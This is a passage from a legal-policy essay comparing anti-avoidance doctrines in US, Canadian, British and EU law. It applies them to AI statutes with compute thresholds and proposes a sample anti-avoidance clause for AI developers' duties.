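Five months earlier, the U.S. Tax Court had taken a view closer to Judge Eid's in *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025). A doctor's businesses had paid just over $4.5 million in premiums to insurance companies that he owned. They also bought commercial cover for many of the same risks, for between $68,000 and $106,000 a year. The judges held unanimously that courts must decide whether the doctrine is relevant separately from the two conditions. *U.S. Tax Court Holds that § 7701(o) Requires Threshold Relevancy Determination*, by Neumann, Vo and colleagues, quotes the court's statement that "Congress could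 hardly have been clearer" on this point. To decide relevance, the judges asked how earlier courts had applied the doctrine to the provision in question. The doctor still lost, and Tax Controversy 360's *Tax Court confirms codified economic substance doctrine requires threshold relevancy determination* (2025) reports that the court upheld the 40% penalty.

The conflict is narrower than it appears, because the appeals court never ruled that "relevant" has no meaning. It called that dispute "a red herring" and decided the case on what Congress had intended. The two approaches would probably give different results for a company that gained an unintended benefit from a purely formal choice, where earlier courts had always applied the provision as written. The law firm Davis Polk expects taxpayers outside the Tenth Circuit, which covers Colorado and five neighbouring states, to be able to rely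 on Patel. The Tax Court followed Patel again in Kadau in May 2026, although the taxpayers had conceded relevance, according to the Federal Tax Procedure Blog (2026). The blog's author, Jack Townsend, sided with the majority in a post on the appeal, *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (2026). He thinks the only threshold question is whether the older judge-made doctrine applies.

Liberty Global asked for a rehearing on 5 June 2026, and four business and taxpayer groups supported it in three briefs, according to Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global* (2026). The Tenth Circuit refused on 17 August, with three of its twelve judges voting to rehear the case (*Liberty Global v. United States*, 2026). There was no sign of a petition to the Supreme Court by early December. The normal deadline passed in mid-November, but a justice can extend it by up to 60 days. The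 ruling is a weaker precedent than one might expect from the sum involved because, as the law firm Covington points out, the company's admissions left the court nothing to decide about how the two conditions work.

### Notice, repair and purpose

Textualists argue that people need notice of the law. The American Forest & Paper Association, which supported Liberty Global, objected that taxpayers who rely in good faith on express provisions could face automatic penalties under a standard nobody can predict (Conventus Law). The National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *Liberty Global Decision Needs Full Attention of Tenth Circuit* adds that many innocent decisions are partly tax-motivated. Textualists also want legislatures to repair their own mistakes, because a judge often cannot tell a mistake from a compromise. The dates in Varian looked like an oversight, but the Tax Court could think of a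 rational explanation, since they matched the start of related changes to the foreign tax credit.

Supporters of purposive reading reply that no legislature can foresee every arrangement. The congressional committee behind section 7701(o) likewise reasoned that rules alone could not prevent all unintended results. Legislatures are also slow to fix flawed laws. In January 2019, the chairman of the House tax committee published a draft correction of the dates, but Congress never acted on it.

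The notice argument is weak for a company like Liberty Global, which went through sixteen versions of its plan and monitored the Treasury for a regulation that would close the gap. The argument is much stronger for Varian, whose tax year began before Congress passed the act and which had not set up any artificial steps. This difference suggests that courts could reasonably disregard steps a firm invents to get round a rule, but leave plain gaps to the legislature. The notice argument also applies mainly to penalties, because ordering a firm to publish a report without fining it for past conduct is much less harsh.

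### What drafters can put in the text

The most familiar way for drafters to guide judges is to include a purpose clause, which states what the law is for. American courts use these clauses to resolve real ambiguity but seldom to override clear wording, and in Varian the Tax Court rejected appeals to Congress's "overarching purpose". A purpose clause in an AI law could settle whether the operations used to write synthetic training texts count towards the 10^26-operation threshold, because the word "trained" is ambiguous. It could not extend the law to a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations, because that number is clearly below the threshold.

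A purpose clause attached to one section works better than a preamble to the whole law. Preambles tend to list several aims, so a firm accused of avoiding a duty can cite the one about promoting innovation. The clause could read "This section is meant to ensure that the public receives a safety report on every model of this scale, whichever companies share the training," and that would leave less room for such an argument.

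In the EU, a law's recitals state its purposes. The Court of Justice often uses them to interpret laws, but held in Nilsson (1998) that a recital has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the law's provisions. Recital 22 of the AI Act, which states the aim of preventing circumvention, can therefore help a court read the rules on foreign systems broadly, but it cannot create a duty on its own. Important aims should also appear in an article.

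Examples show a court how a rule should apply to particular facts. Both examples and exceptions belong in the statute itself. Liberty Global relied on a list of ordinary business transactions that appeared only in a committee report, which helped the trial judge to discount it. McBarnet's research suggests that examples also carry a risk, because companies treated worked examples in accounting guidance as new rules. Australia's Acts Interpretation Act reduces that risk by providing that an example is not exhaustive and may extend the provision it illustrates.

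The same Australian act requires courts to prefer the reading that best achieves a law's purpose. Such rules are rarer in American federal law, but Congress directed courts to construe RICO, its 1970 law against organised crime, "liberally". In Reves v. Ernst & Young (1993), the Supreme Court held that this did not allow courts to apply RICO to new purposes Congress never intended. A narrow rule of construction probably achieves more than a broad one. The definition that let the court treat Project Soy as one transaction is one short sentence, and an AI law could similarly provide that "training" includes a series of connected training runs, whoever carries them out.

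### Relying on the regulator's reading

In the past, federal drafters could also leave a term vague and let an agency define it. Under Chevron (1984), federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled that decision in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024). Courts must now find the best reading themselves, and an agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

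The Tax Court first applied the new rule in Varian, according to Mondaq's *US Tax Court Invokes Loper Bright for the First Time*. A 2019 Treasury regulation in effect gave the correction to section 78 an earlier start date. The government argued that the statute was at least ambiguous and that the court should accept the regulation. The judges found the statute clear and refused.

Under Loper Bright, Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term, and courts then check mainly whether the agency stayed within that power and reasoned properly. If Congress wants an AI regulator to have this power, the law should say so, for example by stating that the regulator "shall define by rule which modified models count as new models". The ruling does not bind state courts reviewing state agencies, but California's courts were already cautious about deferring to agencies. The California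 Supreme Court held in Yamaha (1998) that the weight of an agency's reading depends on circumstances such as the agency's expertise and consistency.

### One clause in three legal systems

Suppose the EU, Britain and the US each enacted the same clause: "A developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a safety report before releasing it." No court has ruled on such a clause, so the answers below are predictions.

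| What the developer does | EU | UK | US federal court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at 9.9 × 10^25 operations | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Trains with 9 × 10^25, renames the model, then adds 9 × 10^25 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Has a sister company carry out the second run | Probably covered | Probably covered | Doubtful |
| Sells only a small model distilled from a large one | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |

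Developers in any jurisdiction can lawfully stop training before they reach the threshold, because the legislature chose the number. Renaming the model to avoid the threshold would fail in any court, even a strictly textualist one, because the ordinary meaning of "using more than 10^26 operations" covers both runs.

The three systems differ most over the sister company. An EU court would read the clause's wording, context and aims together, and would notice that the second company had no purpose except to keep each developer below the threshold. The Halifax test supports the same reading, but the court developed it for firms that claimed a benefit, so a firm avoiding a duty might argue that it does not apply. A British court could treat the two runs as one planned whole, as in Ramsay. An American federal court would more likely start from the principle on which Varian lost in 2026, that a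 company and its affiliates are separate persons. The majority in Liberty Global could draw on 90 years of tax cases, but no comparable doctrine exists for AI laws.

American courts look at economic reality outside tax when Congress uses a broad term. In SEC v. W. J. Howey Co. (1946), for example, the Supreme Court read "investment contract" to cover orange groves sold to investors with a service contract. A numerical threshold gives courts less to interpret. The existing American AI laws are state laws, however, and California's Code of Civil Procedure requires courts to pursue the legislature's intention where possible, so a Californian judge might be more willing to treat the two companies as one. This matters because California's law counts affiliates' revenue but does not clearly count their computing power. The group would also lose little by handing a half-trained model to a sister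 company, since it would keep its most valuable asset.

Distillation would probably succeed as a way around the law in all three systems. A developer has a good commercial reason to distill, so it is hard to argue that the essential aim is to avoid the law. Each step is also real, and a court that viewed the arrangement realistically would still find a small model trained with few operations. Purposive interpretation works best against steps that have no function except to avoid a rule. A legislature that wants to cover distilled models has to say so in the definition.

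## General anti-avoidance rules in tax law

A court that reads a statute by its purpose is still deciding what the words mean, so it can do little when the words are clear and a taxpayer has plainly satisfied them. A general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) also lets courts cancel the tax benefit of an abusive arrangement that complies with every provision, correctly interpreted. If the taxpayer had broken a specific provision, the tax authority would not need the general rule, as the majority noted in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023).

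### The parts of a GAAR

GAARs differ from country to country, but most have five parts:

- an arrangement, which usually includes a whole series of steps;
- a benefit, such as a lower tax bill, a later one or a larger refund;
- a purpose test, which protects people who had good enough reasons apart from tax;
- an abuse test, which protects people who used a tax break as the legislature intended;
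- a consequence, normally the tax that the person would have owed without the abusive steps, sometimes with a penalty.

The purpose test and the abuse test protect different taxpayers. Only the abuse test protects someone who pays into a pension fund mainly to save tax, because governments offer the tax break to encourage that saving. The purpose test can protect a company that builds a factory because it needs one, even if it chooses the financing that attracts the least tax, without a long argument about what the legislature wanted. The American dispute over when the economic substance doctrine is "relevant" was largely about whether that doctrine has an abuse test at all.

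### Canada's section 245

Canada adopted its general anti-avoidance rule in 1988. Parliament had been closing schemes one at a time, which made the tax code longer without stopping the schemes. In 1985-86 corporate tax revenue was C$1.2 billion below the first forecasts, and officials mostly blamed companies' unexpected use of losses from earlier years.

The judges in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada Trustco Mortgage Co. v. Canada* (2005) divided section 245 into three questions:

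1. Did the taxpayer get a tax benefit? This means a reduction, avoidance or deferral of tax, or a larger refund.
2. Was there an "avoidance transaction"? Until 2024, a transaction with a tax benefit was one unless the taxpayer had carried it out primarily for genuine purposes other than that benefit. One such step in a series is enough.
3. Was the avoidance abusive? The court works out why Parliament enacted the provisions that the taxpayer relied on, then decides whether the transactions frustrated that reason.

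The taxpayer has to disprove the first two points and the tax authority has to prove the third. If the third is in doubt, the taxpayer wins.

Canada Trustco, a mortgage lender, won its case in the Supreme Court of Canada. In December 1996 it bought trailers for C$120 million, about C$100 million of it borrowed, and leased them back to the seller through an intermediary. The seller prepaid its rent, and the intermediary set aside enough money to cover the loan. The lender therefore ran little financial risk, but as the trailers' owner it claimed a depreciation deduction of C$31.2 million for 1997. The government argued that Parliament meant this deduction for people who had put money at real risk. The court held that the provisions depend on "cost", which means the price paid, and that Parliament had referred to economic risk expressly where it wanted risk to matter. On the same day, in Mathew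 v. Canada, the court applied the same three-step test to investors who had bought another company's losses through a partnership, and ruled against them.

*Modernizing and Strengthening the General Anti-Avoidance Rule*, a 2022 Government of Canada consultation paper on the rule's weaknesses, lists 24 cases since Canada Trustco in which the courts refused to apply the rule. It failed at the first step in six cases, the second in seven and the third in eleven. Parliament changed the second and third steps in 2024 and added a penalty.

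The second step now has a lower threshold. Under the current text of the Government of Canada's *Income Tax Act* (1985), a transaction with a tax benefit is an avoidance transaction unless it is reasonable to conclude that the benefit was not "one of the main purposes". In Swirsky (2013), the judge accepted that tax planning was one of the main purposes of a share sale between spouses, but found that the primary purpose was to protect assets from creditors. In Loblaw (2018), the judge thought a company in the Loblaw grocery group had misused the Act, but had acted mainly to make money. The judge counted saving foreign tax as one of the non-tax purposes. Both judges decided the cases on other grounds, so their views on purpose were side remarks. Under the new wording, Swirsky would go on to the third step, and Loblaw probably would too.

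For the third step, Parliament added that a significant lack of economic substance "tends to indicate" abuse. Courts may consider whether the taxpayer's chance of profit and risk of loss stayed almost the same, whether the expected tax benefit exceeded the expected non-tax return, and whether the transaction's purpose was almost entirely to obtain the tax benefit. The consultation paper concluded that the trailer leases might reasonably have failed such a test. But Parliament did not make a lack of substance decisive. The paper had warned that an automatic rule would also cover retirement savings and some transfers of losses within a corporate group, both of which the government regards as acceptable.

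The penalty is 25% of the tax saved. It does not apply if the taxpayer disclosed the transaction, or reasonably relied on published guidance or a court decision about an "identical or almost identical" transaction. According to the accountancy firm EY (2024), the penalty applies to transactions from 20 June 2024, and most of the other changes apply to transactions after 2023. The tax authority also has more time to reopen a return.

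### The Deans Knight case

Canadian companies can carry unused losses forward for 20 years and set them against later profits. Under section 111(5) of the Income Tax Act, a company forfeits its old business losses when somebody acquires control of it, unless it carries on the same or a similar business. The rule is meant to stop profitable firms from buying failed ones just for their losses. "Control" here means legal control, which is owning enough shares to elect most of the board.

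Forbes Medi-Tech, which researched drugs and sold food additives, had nearly C$90 million of unused losses and other tax deductions and credits at the end of 2007, and little cash. Its finance chief told the board that a buyer might pay 4 to 4.5 cents on the dollar for them. In 2008 an investment firm called Matco agreed to pay about C$3.8 million, and the parties proceeded as follows:

1. Forbes acquired a new parent company, which took over all its assets and debts. Forbes kept little besides the losses.
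2. Matco paid C$3 million for a loan note that it could convert into 79% of Forbes's equity but only 35% of the votes.
3. Matco guaranteed the parent at least C$800,000 for the other shares, which carried 65% of the votes. The parent did not have to sell them to Matco.
4. Forbes and its parent promised not to issue shares, pay dividends, change the by-laws or start any other business without Matco's consent.
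5. Matco's managing director bought 100 shares through a separate company that did not sign the agreement. If every shareholder had signed, the restrictions on the board would have counted as legal control.
6. Matco found a fund manager, Deans Knight, that wanted to buy cheap corporate debt after the 2008 crash. Forbes took the name Deans Knight, raised over C$100 million from the public in March 2009 and invested it.

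From 2009 to 2012 the company used nearly C$65 million of the old losses and credits against its new profits. Before the Supreme Court, both sides accepted that nobody had acquired legal control and that the first two steps of the test were satisfied. They disagreed only about whether there had been abuse. The Tax Court had ruled for the company, but the appeal court ruled against it, as did the Supreme Court in May 2023, by seven to one.

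The majority distinguished the reason for a provision from the means of achieving it. Parliament wanted to stop unrelated buyers from using a company's losses against another business for the benefit of new shareholders. It chose legal control as the means because legal control is easy to check in the many deals that have nothing to do with tax. Matco had obtained what legal control normally brings, since it could decide who sat on the board, veto the company's decisions and take a large financial stake. After the deal, the company had new assets, shareholders and business, and kept only its tax losses. Deans Knight Income Corporation (2023) announced that it would forfeit about C$21.6 million that it had paid in 2014 while the dispute continued.

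Justice Côté, dissenting, argued that Parliament knew the difference between legal control and control in practice, and used the broader concept elsewhere in the Act. She wrote that when a specific rule leaves a foreseeable gap, the gap is more likely to be intentional. The majority answered that Parliament had extended the loss rule several times, which suggests that it did not want the gap. They contrasted this case with Alta Energy (2021), where the court had found that Canada knowingly left an opening in a tax treaty to attract investors through Luxembourg.

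The majority has the better argument about this deal, because it is hard to see why anyone would buy 100 shares through a separate company except to avoid section 111(5). The "orphan subsidiaries" that McBarnet described also gave a company power without meeting the legal test for control. But the majority also said that some deals short of legal control would remain acceptable, and did not say how much influence is too much, so an investor who wants half of Matco's powers still has to guess whether the deal would be allowed.

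### Britain's double reasonableness test

Britain's general anti-*abuse* rule covers arrangements entered into on or after 17 July 2013. Goodall (2017), in *Tax panel's opinion reinforces anti-avoidance regime*, described its target as the most egregious avoidance. Under the Finance Act 2013, the rule applies only if a tax advantage was the main purpose, or one of the main purposes, of the arrangement and the arrangement is abusive. An arrangement is abusive if entering into it or carrying it out "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in relation to the relevant tax provisions.

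The test is called the "double reasonableness" test because it uses "reasonable" twice. If a judge thinks a scheme was unreasonable but accepts that a sensible and well-informed person could think otherwise, HMRC loses. The court considers whether the scheme's results fit the policy behind the provisions, whether it contains contrived or abnormal steps, and whether its designers meant to exploit a shortcoming in the law. If HMRC proves abuse, it may make "just and reasonable" adjustments to the tax.

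HMRC cannot make final adjustments or charge a penalty under the rule until an independent Advisory Panel has given its opinion, as Tax Journal's *GAAR advisory panel publishes new opinions* (2017) explains. An HMRC officer first writes to the taxpayer, who has 45 days to reply. HMRC may then refer the case to the Panel, where three members consider it. HMRC then decides what to do, and the taxpayer can appeal to a tribunal. According to Ross Martin's *More GAAR Advisory Panel opinions in HMRC's favour*, the tribunal must take the Panel's opinion into account but is not bound by it.

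Under the GAAR Advisory Panel's terms of reference (2018), members consider whether the arrangement "is or is not a reasonable course of action". The tribunal must also consider whether someone could reasonably hold the opposite view, so a divided Panel would be useful evidence for the taxpayer. *Dirty dozen*, a review by the Scottish accountancy body ICAS, found that the members were unanimous in every case it covered.

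The Panel's first published opinion, in August 2017, concerned a company that had rewarded key employees by buying and selling gold bullion, with an obligation to pay money to an employee trust later. The Panel found the arrangements abnormal and contrived. In another early opinion, it saw no reason other than tax to involve a trust when taking cash out of a company. Bullion schemes came before the Panel three times. Since 2016, HMRC has been able to apply one opinion to everyone who used an equivalent scheme.

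For arrangements since September 2016, a taxpayer who loses under the rule also owes a penalty of 60% of the tax advantage. Taxpayers can avoid the penalty by correcting their returns before HMRC refers the case to the Panel. This encourages users of a scheme to give up once they learn that HMRC intends to challenge it.

### Rules elsewhere

Australia's general anti-avoidance rule is Part IVA of its Income Tax Assessment Act 1936. Article 6 of the EU's Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive has required member states to have one for corporate tax since 2019. The principal purpose test, which many countries added to their tax treaties after 2017, prevents companies from routing income through a country only to use its treaties.

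| Rule | Purpose test | Abuse test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Part IVA | Tax benefit was the sole or dominant purpose, judged by eight listed factors | None as a separate step | Tax office cancels the benefit; penalty of 50%, or 25% if the taxpayer had a reasonably arguable case |
| EU directive, Article 6 | Tax advantage was the main purpose or one of the main purposes | Advantage defeats the aim of the tax law, and the arrangement lacks valid commercial reasons that reflect economic reality | State ignores the arrangement; national law decides on any penalty |
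| Treaty principal purpose test | Treaty benefit was one of the principal purposes | Taxpayer keeps the benefit by showing that it fits the treaty provision's aim | State refuses the treaty benefit; no penalty in the test itself |

A high purpose threshold can partly replace an abuse test. Australia can do without a separate abuse test because few ordinary deals have tax as their dominant purpose. The treaty test has a much lower threshold and requires the taxpayer to show that the benefit was legitimate, so it favours the tax authority most. Canada's 2024 amendments moved its purpose test closer to the treaty version but left the burden of proving abuse with the government.

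### Do the rules work?

Canada has the longer published record of the two main examples. Between 1988 and March 2021, tax officials considered its general anti-avoidance rule in about 1,600 audit cases and applied it in over 1,300, although in about half of those only as a fallback argument. Assessments that relied on the rule came to C$4.1 billion over the six fiscal years to 2021, but the amount finally collected was expected to be lower, according to the consultation paper.

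Comparing the 24 court defeats with the 1,300 cases does not give a win rate, because most of the cases never reached a judge. The paper reports only that the government won a "significant proportion" of them, without giving a number.

The evidence on deterrence is mixed. The paper described the rule as reasonably effective and reported that many aggressive plans do not go ahead because the rule would probably apply. But it also reported that the rule had not ended the cycle of schemes and targeted fixes, and that officials kept finding arrangements with the same results as ones the courts had already rejected. The taxpayers who used these arrangements expected to lose if officials noticed.

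Their decision is easy to explain with the condition for when avoidance pays. Without a penalty, a taxpayer who loses under a GAAR pays the tax that was due anyway, plus interest and advisers' fees. Leaving out interest, avoidance pays if

$$p < \frac{1 - R/S}{1 + k}$$

where p is the chance that the scheme fails, S is the tax saved, R is the cost of setting up the scheme, and k is the penalty as a share of that tax. Suppose the scheme costs a tenth of what it saves. Avoidance then pays on average if the chance of failure is below 90% with no penalty, below 72% with Canada's 25% penalty, and below 56% with Britain's 60%. Even the British penalty is therefore too low to deter a scheme with an even chance of failing. That would take a penalty above 80%. The consultation paper thought that a penalty of 100% might make people reluctant to apply the rule at all.

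Britain has used its rule much less. Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022) counted 19 published opinions by June 2022, at least 80% of them about contrived ways of paying employees. HMRC labelled a January 2026 opinion "Case 31" in its file name, which suggests roughly 30 referrals in 13 years. The number of taxpayers affected is larger because one opinion can cover many users of a scheme.

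Nearly all the published opinions that commentators have described went against the taxpayer. Chartered Accountants Ireland's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinions* mentions one, about repaying a shareholder's loan, that deals with when arrangements may not be abusive. HMRC chooses which schemes to refer and has mostly chosen blatant ones, so its success shows little about how the test would work in a close case. Tax Adviser suggested that a broader range of opinions would help taxpayers understand which arrangements count as abusive.

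Similar schemes have also come back. The GAAR Advisory Panel's *Anonymised and sub-Panel approved version of the Opinion Notice* (2020) rejected a scheme that reduced inheritance tax by buying shares in a new company and giving them to an employee trust. The panel rejected a closely related scheme in its *Anonymised and sub-panel approved version of the Opinion Notice* (2026). The recurrence is weak evidence that the first opinion failed to deter anyone, because the second taxpayer may have acted before 2020. HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 29 July 2026* (2026) concerns another scheme for disguising pay.

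A better test would compare the tax that companies paid before and after a country adopted a GAAR, but governments seldom adopt one on its own. China's rule took effect in January 2008, and *The Effect of the General Anti-Avoidance Rule on Corporate Tax Avoidance in China* (Leung, Richardson and Taylor, 2019) found less avoidance by listed companies afterwards. But the same law cut the main corporate tax rate from 33% to 25%, which made avoidance less profitable, and brought in rules on loans between related companies and on profits kept in foreign subsidiaries. A comparison over time cannot easily separate the effect of the GAAR from those of the other changes. Britain has the same problem, because the tax lost to marketed schemes fell over a period in which HMRC also gained disclosure rules and the power to demand disputed tax early.

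The case that GAARs deter avoidance therefore rests mostly on reports from the officials who administer them. Their account is believable for cautious taxpayers, who have the most to lose from a public defeat, but much less so for determined ones.

### The rule-of-law objection

Critics argue that nobody can know in advance what a GAAR requires, because the outcome depends on the reason behind a provision, which Parliament may never have written down. In Deans Knight, a Tax Court judge and one Supreme Court justice found no abuse, while the appeal court and seven Supreme Court justices found that there was abuse. The final ruling came 15 years after the 2008 deal. If experienced judges disagreed after hearing full argument, the company's advisers could hardly have known the answer at the time.

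Critics also object that a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) gives officials and judges too much power. In Canada, only the tax authority can invoke the rule, so officials choose which taxpayers face it. A committee reviews proposed cases, but all its members are officials from the tax authority and two government departments. Legislatures may also draft less carefully if they expect the GAAR to fix their mistakes, leaving judges to settle questions of tax policy that elected members should have settled. Justice Côté warned of "unbounded judicial discretion". The law firm Osler (2022) argued that the proposed changes to Canada's GAAR were out of proportion to the problem and would undermine certainty.

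Defenders of GAARs point first to guidance. HMRC publishes worked examples of arrangements that it would and would not consider abusive, and the Advisory Panel approves the guidance. The examples help with schemes that resemble them, but HMRC's *Notes on Amendments Part D* warns that normal behaviour in one context may be exceptional in another, so a taxpayer with an unusual transaction learns little from the examples.

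An advance ruling gives more certainty because the taxpayer describes the plan and the authority commits to an answer. Canada and Australia both give rulings on their GAARs. In France, a taxpayer who fully discloses a plan and gets no reply within six months is safe from the abuse procedure. Britain offers no clearance under its GAAR. But rulings are slow and expensive, and a firm may not want to describe its plans to the authority.

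Independent panels address the concern that these rules give officials too much power. The British Panel's members come from outside HMRC, and its opinions are public when HMRC can conceal the taxpayer's identity. Its independence is limited because HMRC's commissioners appoint the members and HMRC alone decides which cases to refer. HMRC can also pursue a case against the Panel's advice, although a tribunal hearing the case would see that advice.

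The last reply is that people who plan close to the line accept the risk of crossing it. British judges sometimes compare them to skaters on thin ice, who cannot expect a sign at the spot where they will fall in. The prospectus for Deans Knight's share offer warned investors that the tax authority might successfully challenge the losses. The majority made a similar point about GAAR cases, which mostly involve well-advised parties and carefully planned transactions. This reply is convincing for Matco, but less so for a family business with mixed motives, which the 2024 amendments made more likely to reach the third step.

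The British test deals with the objection more directly, because a taxpayer whose position is reasonably arguable wins. Matco's deal might have survived it, since two judges saw no abuse, although the purchase of the 100 shares looks contrived. But the British rule only covers extreme schemes. Canada's rule covers more, and its 25% penalty can apply to a taxpayer who had an arguable case but neither disclosed the deal nor found a nearly identical precedent. A legislature could use the Canadian test to decide whether to cancel the tax benefit and the British test to decide whether to impose a penalty.

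## A general anti-avoidance clause for AI statutes

The best-known AI statutes, such as the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and South Korea's AI Basic Act, have no general clause like these tax rules that lets a regulator or court set aside an abusive arrangement. American state legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 alone, so a less prominent bill may well have one. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in September 2025, would deal with an outdated threshold by letting the energy secretary propose a new definition.

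Some narrower provisions exist. The EU can fine a provider that misclassifies a system "in order to circumvent" the high-risk duties. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have directed courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability and this would frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages. That would have helped the state collect money but would not have brought a model under the law. The bill's first version also covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, but legislators removed that test before the final vote.

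### Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act

The nearest working example of a general anti-avoidance clause in technology law is Article 13 of the European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA). The DMA places special duties on "gatekeepers", the companies behind the largest online platforms. A company normally becomes a gatekeeper by passing numerical thresholds, such as 45 million monthly users in the EU for the service concerned. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), a review of the DMA's first years, there are seven gatekeepers with 23 regulated services.

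Paragraph 1 of Article 13 protects the thresholds by barring a company from using any means to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services to get around them. If a company does so, the Commission may still designate it as a gatekeeper. Under paragraph 4, a gatekeeper may not engage in "any behaviour that undermines effective compliance" with its duties, whether through contracts, technology or interface design. Paragraph 6 also bars gatekeepers from making it "unduly difficult" for people to use their rights under the DMA.

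The Commission has to show a purpose under Article 13(1), but under Article 13(4) the effect is enough. The sanction for breaching Article 13 alone is mild, because the Commission can specify what the gatekeeper must do but can impose the heavy fines only if the gatekeeper disobeys or has also broken one of the main duties.

The Commission's best-known cases rest on those main duties. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million under Article 5(4), which requires gatekeepers to let app developers promote outside offers to their customers and make contracts with them, free of charge. Apple allowed developers only one link to outside offers per app in each national store, and the link could lead only to the developer's own website. Customers saw a warning screen every time, developers could not pre-fill the customer's details, and Apple charged up to 17% on purchases made within seven days.

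Apple argued that to "allow" something means only to permit it. The European Commission replied in *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.4.2025* (2025) that Article 8(1) requires a gatekeeper's compliance measures to be effective in achieving the law's objectives, so developers had to be able to direct customers elsewhere in practice. The Commission also cited Article 13(4) when it rejected Apple's ban on opening web pages inside an app, but only to support its reading of Article 5(4).

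The Commission fined Meta at the same time under Article 5(2), which limits how gatekeepers combine personal data. The decision concerned March to November 2024, when users had to choose between consenting and paying for a subscription (European Audiovisual Observatory, *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*). In the Commission's view, Meta should also have offered an equivalent service that used less personal data. In *Why the Commission’s Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA*, Lamb (2025), Meta's vice president for legal affairs, called the decision "both incorrect and unlawful". Meta appealed. In a case comment, Gorecka described the Commission's emerging approach in both cases as outcomes-oriented.

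This approach defeated literal compliance on paper, but practical results came slowly. Apple replaced its old charge on linked purchases with new ones. *DMA Health Check* (2026), by the Coalition for App Fairness, which campaigns against Apple's terms, called them the same fees under new labels. In August 2026, after talks with the Commission, Apple merged a 2% acquisition fee and a 5% to 13% services fee into a single 15% commission on linked purchases. Wolters Kluwer's *Progress at the Expense of Accountability* argues that the new terms still fall short of Article 5(4). It also objects that the Commission imposed no periodic penalties, and that a private settlement leaves no reasoned decision for outsiders to challenge. Meta's dispute took a similar course, and since January 2026 its users have had a free option with less personalised advertising. For AI, the lack of a reasoned decision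 may matter as much as the delay, because a general clause becomes predictable only if regulators and courts publish their reasons.

The DMA's thresholds have worked more smoothly, and the Commission has mostly not had to examine companies' motives. A company above the thresholds can argue that its service is not an important gateway to customers, and the Commission has 45 working days to assess the argument. Of 15 such requests, the Commission accepted seven outright, rejected three and investigated five further. It can also designate a service below the thresholds after an investigation, as it did with Apple's iPadOS in April 2024. When Apple argued that its App Store was not a single service across different devices, the Commission concluded that it was. The EU AI Act's presumption of systemic risk works in much the same way.

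### What an AI regulator could restore

When a tax office wins a case under a general anti-avoidance rule, the taxpayer pays late and the public ends up roughly where it would have been. An AI regulator can order a developer to meet a duty it avoided, but how much that helps depends on the duty.

| Duty | What late compliance achieves |
|---|---|
| Safety framework, registration, regular audits | Nearly everything, from that day on |
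| Safety report before release | Informs people who already use the model |
| Incident report within 15 days or 72 hours | Little, if the evidence has gone |
| Security for model weights | Nothing, if someone has already copied them |

Delay also changes the incentive to avoid. Suppose complying costs a developer *c* a month and the regulator needs *D* months to bring the model under the law. If the order applies only from then on, the developer keeps the savings from those months even though it lost. Avoidance therefore pays, even for a developer that is certain to lose, if

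$$c \times D > R + F$$

where R is the cost of the arrangement and F is the fine. Take an assumed cost of compliance of $250,000 a month, a delay of 18 months, $1 million for restructuring and California's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation. The developer comes out $2.5 million ahead. In tax the delay matters much less, because interest makes up for it. The Chelsea Barracks case took 11 years and Deans Knight 15, and few AI models will still be in use after a fraction of that time.

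A tax benefit is also a sum of money, so a legislature can set the penalty as a percentage of it. A developer that escapes an AI law may be able to release a model three weeks earlier or avoid showing its competitors a safety report, and neither benefit has an obvious monetary value. A share of the model's revenue would be a more workable basis for the penalty, although it would miss models that a developer uses only in-house.

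Finally, courts have less experience with AI statutes than with tax law. The judges in Deans Knight could consult a long legislative history, and American courts can look back to Gregory. A judge applying SB 53 has less than a year of practice to draw on, which is another reason to attach a purpose clause to each duty.

### A sample clause

A clause that takes these differences into account might read as follows:

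1. This section applies to an arrangement if, without it, a person would owe a duty under this Act for a model or system; if avoiding that duty was one of the arrangement's main purposes; and if the arrangement defeats the purpose that this Act states for the duty.
2. An arrangement includes a series of connected steps, whoever carries them out. A decision to train a model with less computing power, or not to offer a system for a regulated use, is not by itself an arrangement.
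3. In deciding whether an arrangement defeats the purpose of a duty, the regulator and the courts must consider whether any step lacks a substantial function apart from avoiding the duty, whether the public faces much the same risks as without the arrangement, and whether the legislature chose to leave such conduct outside the duty.
4. The regulator may, by a notice with reasons, treat the model or system as covered from a stated date and name the person who must perform each duty. The date may not be earlier than the day on which the regulator warned that person.
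5. The regulator may impose a penalty for the period before that date only if the person did not disclose the arrangement and nobody could reasonably have thought it consistent with the purpose of the duty.
6. A person who intends to carry out an arrangement may ask the regulator for a ruling on it. The regulator must answer within 45 working days and publish its reasons without confidential details. A ruling binds the regulator for two years if the request was accurate and complete. If the regulator misses the deadline, it may still apply paragraph 4 but may not impose a penalty for the period before it issues a notice.

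The purpose test in paragraph 1 follows Canada's current wording, and paragraph 5 borrows from Britain's double reasonableness test. Together they make it fairly easy to bring a model under the law but hard to punish a developer for past conduct.

The warning in paragraph 4 is the most important part of the clause. A regulator that learns of a scheme before release can warn the developer that day, without proving anything first. If the developer releases the model anyway and later loses, the law covers the model from the date of the warning, so releasing it without a report was a breach. The developer can no longer profit from delay, because the formula's *D* now runs only until the warning. This depends on the regulator hearing about the scheme in time, which a duty to disclose would make more likely.

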